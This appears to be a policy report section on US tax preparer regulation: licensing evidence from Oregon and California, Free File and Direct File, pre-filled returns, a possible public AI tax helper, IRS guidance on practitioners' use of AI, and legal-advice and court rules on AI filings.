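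Erb (2026) reports in *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House* that the Senate replaced the text of H.R. 5349, a narrow tax bill the House had already passed, with the TAS Act's 65 reforms and approved it without objection. The House had held its last votes two weeks earlier and was not due back until November 9. The day after the Senate approved the bill, business groups were urging the House to pass it swiftly, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act* (2026). If the House does not agree to the Senate's text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill dies and the process starts again.

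There is little open opposition, so the delay seems to have more to do with priorities than disagreement. Preparer standards have also had to be part of a large package with provisions on refunds, appeals and online accounts. This makes the standards easier to pass, but a dispute over an unrelated provision can hold them up.

### Whether licensing makes returns more accurate

Oregon and California have licensed or registered tax preparers for many years. GAO's *Tax Preparers* (2008) compared federal returns from these states with those from the rest of the country, using the IRS's random audits for tax year 2001. It counted a return as accurate if auditors changed the tax by less than $100.

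| | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Courses before starting work | 60 hours | 80 hours |
| Examination | None | Yes, with a 54% pass rate |
| Courses each year | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| Yearly cost of the program per preparer | $29 | $123 |
| Odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate, compared with the rest of the country | 22% lower | 72% higher |

Odds that are 72% higher do not mean that 72% more returns were accurate. For a moderately complicated return with income over $100,000, GAO calculated a 74% chance of accuracy with an Oregon preparer and 55% with a Californian one. The odds in Oregon are 0.74 ÷ 0.26, so the odds elsewhere are

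(0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ 1.72 = 1.65

which is a 62% chance. Oregon's advantage on such a return was therefore about 12 percentage points. That is still a large difference, and it remained after GAO allowed for how complicated the returns were.

GAO could not show that licensing caused Oregon's better results. There were no audits from before the programs began, and some states without rules also did better than average. Oregon's preparers may have included more accountants, and its residents may be more careful or more honest about their taxes.

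Oregon's program was cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it explains only a little of the difference. Auditors added about $250 less to the average Oregon return than to similar ones elsewhere. With 1.56 million filers, that came to $390 million more in federal tax paid on time. The program cost about $6 million a year, including preparers' fees, courses and study time. The IRS expects about $4 for every $1 it spends on enforcement, and by that standard licensing needed to bring in

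4 × $6 million = $24 million

or about 6% of the $390 million. But the $250 covers all returns, and just over half of Oregon's filers did their own. Licensing can't have made those more accurate, except perhaps by leading some people away from bad preparers.

The extra money went to the federal government. Oregon's taxpayers paid more of what they owed on time and presumably faced fewer demands for repayment later. Preparers funded the program through their fees, spent time meeting its requirements, and probably passed on some of the cost to customers. Applicants who failed the test lost the chance to work as preparers, though this may have protected the people who would have hired them.

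Licensing may also have made help harder to find. An Oregon preparer has to work under a more experienced consultant, an accountant or a lawyer, and a tax chain told GAO that it had trouble opening a rural office because it couldn't find a supervisor. In Oregon, 49% of taxpayers used a preparer, compared with 58% nationally. Higher fees may have been one reason, but GAO had no data on prices.

Later research is consistent with this. *Regulation and Tax Preparer Qualifications* used the short-lived federal program and the state programs to study how regulation affects who works as a preparer. It found that regulation was associated with a larger share of highly qualified preparers, and it found some evidence of better returns and higher fees. A low-income parent could end up worse off if her fee rises by more than the mistakes would have cost her. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Return Preparers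 and Tax Professionals* doubts that training necessarily makes people better at preparing returns. California's results are consistent with that doubt, since the state required courses but no test. The TAS Act would do the same, so Oregon's results are weak evidence of what it would achieve.

### Testing AI tools as Oregon tests preparers

Cheap software has already made it easier to become a tax preparer. In Surgent's *Tax Preparer Regulation*, Karen Hawkins, then the head of the IRS office that oversees tax professionals, says the software let people start tax businesses they would never have considered before. She criticized those who rely on it "as if it does everything for them". AI could bring in many more such people. The TAS Act's standards would cover them, because anyone paid to prepare a return needs an identification number. But the standards would not apply to someone who uses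 a chatbot to do her own return, because there is no preparer.

Coursework requirements make no sense for a language model, but a regulator could test one with an examination. Oregon's board spent about $490,000 in 2007 to oversee 3,993 people. If running one test return through an AI tool cost $20, a regulator could run 1,000 returns for $20,000 and measure the tool's error rate to within about three percentage points. GAO's 19 visits to preparers were too few for that precision. The result would apply to everyone using that version of the tool, provided the company did not know the cases in advance. The regulator would still need experts to write the cases and would have to repeat the test when the model changed.

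An examination of this kind could check whether the tool asks for the facts it needs, but not whether users answer correctly.

No federal law requires such a test. In June 2026, an IRS advisory committee called for safeguards on both AI and preparers (Cohn, 2026, *IRS advisory committee recommends AI, preparer safeguards*). The recommendation came within a few years of the first tax chatbots, much sooner than human preparers reached a comparable stage. But similar committees have recommended preparer standards for years without result.

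### Free File and the companies that ran it

The US government has offered three kinds of free tax help, with different limits on who can use them.

| | Who could use it in 2025 | Share of all returns |
|---|---|---|
| Free File | People with incomes up to $84,000, about 70% of filers | 2% |
| Volunteer sites | Mainly people with incomes up to about $67,000, older people and people with disabilities or limited English | 2% |
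| Direct File | People in 25 states with fairly simple returns, about 32 million in all | 0.2% |

Free File began in 2002, when tax software companies agreed to offer free products to people below an income limit and the IRS agreed not to build its own. The companies gained the most from this deal, because it kept a free public competitor out of their market for two decades. They also had little reason to make the free products easy to find.

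In 2019 the news organization ProPublica reported that Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had added code to its Free File page that kept the page out of Google's search results. People who searched for free filing instead found a different product, which charged many of them once they had entered their information. The Treasury's inspector general for tax estimated in 2020 that more than 14 million people who qualified for Free File had paid for software to file their 2018 returns. Some may have wanted extra features, but many probably did not know they could file for free.

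The dispute came at a bad time for the companies because Congress was considering a bill that would have written Free File into law. The House removed that clause before passing the rest, according to The Hill's *House passes bipartisan IRS reform bill without 'Free File' provision*. Senator Ron Wyden said he would work toward "a public filing program run by the IRS", ThinkAdvisor (2019) reported. At the end of the year, the IRS banned companies from hiding their free pages and dropped its promise not to compete with them.

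H&R Block left the program in 2020 and Intuit in 2021. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all 50 states, without admitting wrongdoing. The money went to about 4.4 million people, or roughly $32 each, less than many had paid for a single return. It reached them four years after the first reports and up to six years after they had paid.

Volunteer sites have a better record on quality. A witness told the Senate Finance Committee that, apart from accountants and enrolled agents, unpaid volunteers were the only preparers who faced testing and oversight. In 2016 GAO found that non-credentialed preparers made errors on refundable credits more often than volunteers did, though the volunteers' clients may have had simpler returns. A mother who pays $400 to a storefront preparer may be getting worse help than she could have had for free. The sites rely on volunteers' time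 and are open mainly during tax season, so they could not easily serve many more people.

### The end of Direct File

Direct File opened to people in 12 states in 2024 and 25 states in 2025. Users answered a series of questions in order, as in commercial software, but saw no sales pitches. People filed about 141,000 returns with it in the first year and 297,000 in the second. Most users who answered a survey liked it, but people who gave up before finishing were less likely to answer.

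Software companies and many Republicans in Congress opposed Direct File. They argued that it duplicated free products, that few people used it, and that the agency that audits returns should not also help prepare them. The last objection is serious, because an agency that collects taxes has less reason than a private preparer to search for every deduction. But companies that sell tax software profit when people do not know about a free product. In November 2025 the IRS told the participating states that Direct File would not be available in 2026.

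The dispute over cost depends on how much use would have grown. The Treasury put the cost of the 2025 season at about $41 million, or

$41 million ÷ 297,000 = $138

per return, which is close to what a cheap preparer charges. But most of the cost of software is in building and maintaining it. If a tenth of the 32 million eligible people had used it and the total cost had doubled, each return would have cost about $26. Two seasons were too short to find out whether that many people would ever have come. Use did double in a year, but less than 1% of those eligible filed with it, even though it was free and came from the government.

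The main users of Direct File saved perhaps $50 to $200 each in fees, and most had switched from another filing method. To use it, a person had to decide to file, learn that the service existed and pass an identity check. Someone who did not know she was owed a credit would rarely have completed these steps.

### Returns that the government fills in

A pre-filled return removes most of those steps. The tax agency fills in what employers and banks have already reported, and the taxpayer checks it, corrects it if necessary and approves it. Denmark and several other countries do this for most people.

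In 2008, Denmark, where filing taxes was already easy, began using reports from charities to fill in people's deductions for donations. Gillitzer and Skov (2018), in *The Use of Third-Party Information Reporting for Tax Deductions*, found that the number of people who received the deduction roughly doubled. The total amount deducted rose much less, because the gifts that had gone unclaimed were mostly small.

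*Automatic Tax Filing* (Goodman, Lim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how accurately US tax returns could be filled in using information the IRS already had. It tested this on a large sample of returns for 2019 by comparing the results with what people had filed. Between 41% and 48% of the returns were correct. Accuracy was higher for people who had lower incomes, were single or had fewer dependents. The method therefore works best for many of the people who can least afford a preparer, though not for parents claiming the EITC, because the IRS does not know where a child lived.

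Their results for people who had not filed are even more relevant. The pre-filled returns indicated refunds for 12 million of them, worth $9 billion, or an average of $750 each. If the government offered these people a filing tool and 1% used it, as with Direct File, they would receive about $90 million. If it sent each of them a completed return and half approved it, they would receive $4.5 billion. The second figure assumes that the IRS has their current addresses and that they trust the letter, and some of the refunds could be wrong. But it is 50 times the first figure, so it would still be larger under much less favorable assumptions.

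Tax software companies stand to lose customers to pre-filled returns and have opposed them for years. Some conservatives also oppose them because they fear that people will accept whatever figure the government proposes, even if it is too high. A waitress, for example, could overpay because she does not notice a missing deduction. She might also leave out her tips if she thinks the completed form shows that the IRS has everything it needs.

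### A public AI helper

A government could offer AI help by running its own helper, paying companies to provide one free, or giving people money to buy one. Sharp and colleagues' "universal basic agency" would be the most ambitious version. The record of free tax help suggests what would go wrong with each.

A public helper that people have to seek out would probably have the same users as Direct File, mostly people who would have filed anyway. A helper that starts from the government's own records would bring larger gains. It could write to a mother who has not filed, tell her that she may be owed $750, show her the half-completed return and ask where her son lived. AI could make a pre-filled return much more useful, because it can ask for the missing facts in Spanish and at any hour. The combination would also be more useful than an AI tool alone, since she would not have to find her wage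 statement first.

Paying companies would be faster, and they already have the best models. But a company that also sells a paid version would have the same reason as the Free File companies to hide the free one. A government could reduce this problem by paying for each completed free claim rather than for making a product available. Vouchers would let people choose, but the household with the most to gain would have to fill out another form to get one. If companies raised their prices in response, they would keep part of the subsidy.

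Privacy would be a greater obstacle for a public helper than it was for Direct File. Someone who is afraid to tell the IRS about years of unfiled returns will avoid the helper if they think an auditor can read the conversation. A library, a legal aid organization or a court help desk could run the service instead, as long as the law kept its records from the IRS.

Someone also has to pay when a public AI helper gives a wrong answer. US law already cancels a tax penalty caused by incorrect written advice from the IRS, if the taxpayer made a specific written request and gave accurate facts. Congress could extend this protection to anyone who follows a public AI helper's answer. They would still owe the tax, but not the 20% penalty, and the government would have a reason to test the helper properly.

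Software companies would probably oppose a public helper, and lawyers might object to one that gives legal advice. The US government currently has no such service.

### Questions that preparers must ask

Since the late 1990s, paid preparers who claim the EITC for a client have had to exercise due diligence. They must ask enough questions to judge whether the client qualifies, record the answers and complete a checklist, Form 8867. The fine for each failure is now over $600. Congress imposed this requirement within a few years of the IRS tightening its own checks on EITC claims.

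GAO's undercover visits showed that the duty has not stopped the mistakes. In 2025, preparers gave the Center for Taxpayer Rights' testers a checklist with only 15 of the 25 returns. A preparer can also fill in the checklist without asking the client anything, and the client is unlikely to complain because they want the refund.

In 2022 GAO recommended that the IRS finish a single strategy for dealing with tax preparers across all its programs. The IRS agreed, but in June 2025 officials told GAO that they couldn't do so because of staff cuts and a reorganization. Clients therefore have less protection than one would expect from the number of written rules.

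The same duty would be easier to enforce on an AI tool. A regulator could require any tool that completes an EITC claim to ask where each child lived and save the answer, then use test cases to check whether it does. A parent who does her own return with a chatbot's help does not have to complete the preparer's checklist. She may be glad to avoid the extra questions, but they could keep her from having to repay the credit. The duty could also lead a cautious AI company to turn away families with difficult cases, as some preparers did with the Center's testers.

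### The tax agency's guidelines on AI

On June 24, 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the IRS explained how its existing rules apply to professionals who use AI. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* sets out the main points:

- **Checking.** Professionals remain fully responsible for their work and must verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces.
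- **Fees.** They may not charge for hours that AI saved them, and should pass the savings on to clients.
- **Client data.** They should use only secure AI tools that their firm has approved. Disclosing tax information without authorization can be a crime.
- **Firm procedures.** Firms must train staff, monitor accuracy and vet AI tools from outside suppliers.

The guidelines mainly restate old duties, so professional bodies had little to oppose. The rule on fees could help clients most, at least those who pay by the hour. If an accountant charges $200 an hour and AI cuts a job from three hours to one, the client should pay $400 less. The rule is harder to apply to fixed fees, because the price isn't tied to a number of hours.

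A client who switches from a tax professional to a chatbot loses the protection of one of the older professional duties. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* explains that professionals giving written tax advice may not take into account the chance that a return won't be audited. An accountant who wrote "the IRS will never notice" could face discipline, while a chatbot's maker has no professional license to lose.

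These rules cover lawyers, accountants, enrolled agents and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. They do not cover the 519,000 registered preparers with neither a credential nor the voluntary training, because preparing a return does not count as representing a taxpayer, the same distinction that decided *Loving*. Most people who pay for help with an EITC claim use non-credentialed preparers, so the guidelines mostly benefit businesses and better-off households. The cashier whose storefront preparer pastes her details into a free chatbot gains very little. The criminal law on disclosing tax information protects her, but she would have to find out what the preparer had done.

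### Who may give legal advice

US states generally allow only lawyers to give legal advice about a person's specific case. Everyone else can provide general information, such as what an eviction notice is. The rule protects people from bad advice and lawyers from competition. It is easiest to defend where people can choose between a lawyer and an unqualified adviser, but most people sued over a debt have neither.

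A New York case tested this rule. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train nonlawyers to help defendants in debt cases fill in a one-page answer, free of charge. In 2022 a federal judge allowed it to begin, reasoning that advice is a form of speech. In September 2025 an appeals court overturned that order and told the judge to apply a test more favorable to the state. Such help would benefit defendants who now lose by default, sometimes over money they do not owe.

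AI companies face the same rule, but regulators have mostly relied on consumer law. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In early 2025, the FTC finalized an order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. This approach punishes false advertising but still lets people ask a chatbot legal questions about their landlord.

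New York Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, took a stricter approach. It proposed to make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that only a licensed professional, such as a lawyer, could lawfully give. Telling users they were talking to a machine would not have protected the owner. Such a law would let a tenant who lost her home after bad advice from a chatbot sue the company. But the cheapest way for a company to avoid liability is to refuse legal questions. That would mostly hurt tenants who can't afford a lawyer, because they would lose the help that chatbots had given them.

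Holding companies liable for careless errors would do less harm than banning advice. For example, a company might have to pay if its tool invented a deadline or a court case, but not if it gave a reasonable answer that a judge later rejected. Insurance could spread the cost over millions of users. The tax rules aren't a close model, because they penalize the preparer and leave clients to sue for their own losses.

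### Court rules on AI filings

Courts reacted to AI faster than tax regulators did. In 2023, within weeks of the news that two New York lawyers had cited invented cases in a court filing, a federal judge in Texas ordered lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-written text. Other judges issued their own versions, so a person suing without a lawyer now has to find out what her judge requires.

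Lawyers have resisted special rules for AI, mainly because they already have a duty to check what they file. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI, but it abandoned the proposal in June 2024 after lawyers objected. The next month, the American Bar Association issued an opinion that applied lawyers' existing duties to AI. Several state bars have done the same on matters such as competence, confidentiality and billing, according to the National Law Review.

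Only some of those duties apply to people without lawyers. They too must not file false statements, but no bar association trains or warns them. The IRS guidelines list sanctions for invented citations, including fines of several thousand dollars and default judgments. A law firm can afford a $3,000 fine, but the same fine would equal everything a woman is seeking when she sues over $3,000 in unpaid wages.

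Rules that require people to disclose AI use may also work against someone without a lawyer. If she admits to using AI, the judge may read her complaint with more suspicion, while a lawyer who used the same tool has a professional reputation to offset it. People who don't know about the rule will break it by accident. A court could instead check citations when it receives a document, as South Korea has begun to do with case numbers, and send the document back if it cites cases that don't exist. She could then correct the mistake before it harmed her, and the judge and her opponent would not have to search for those cases.
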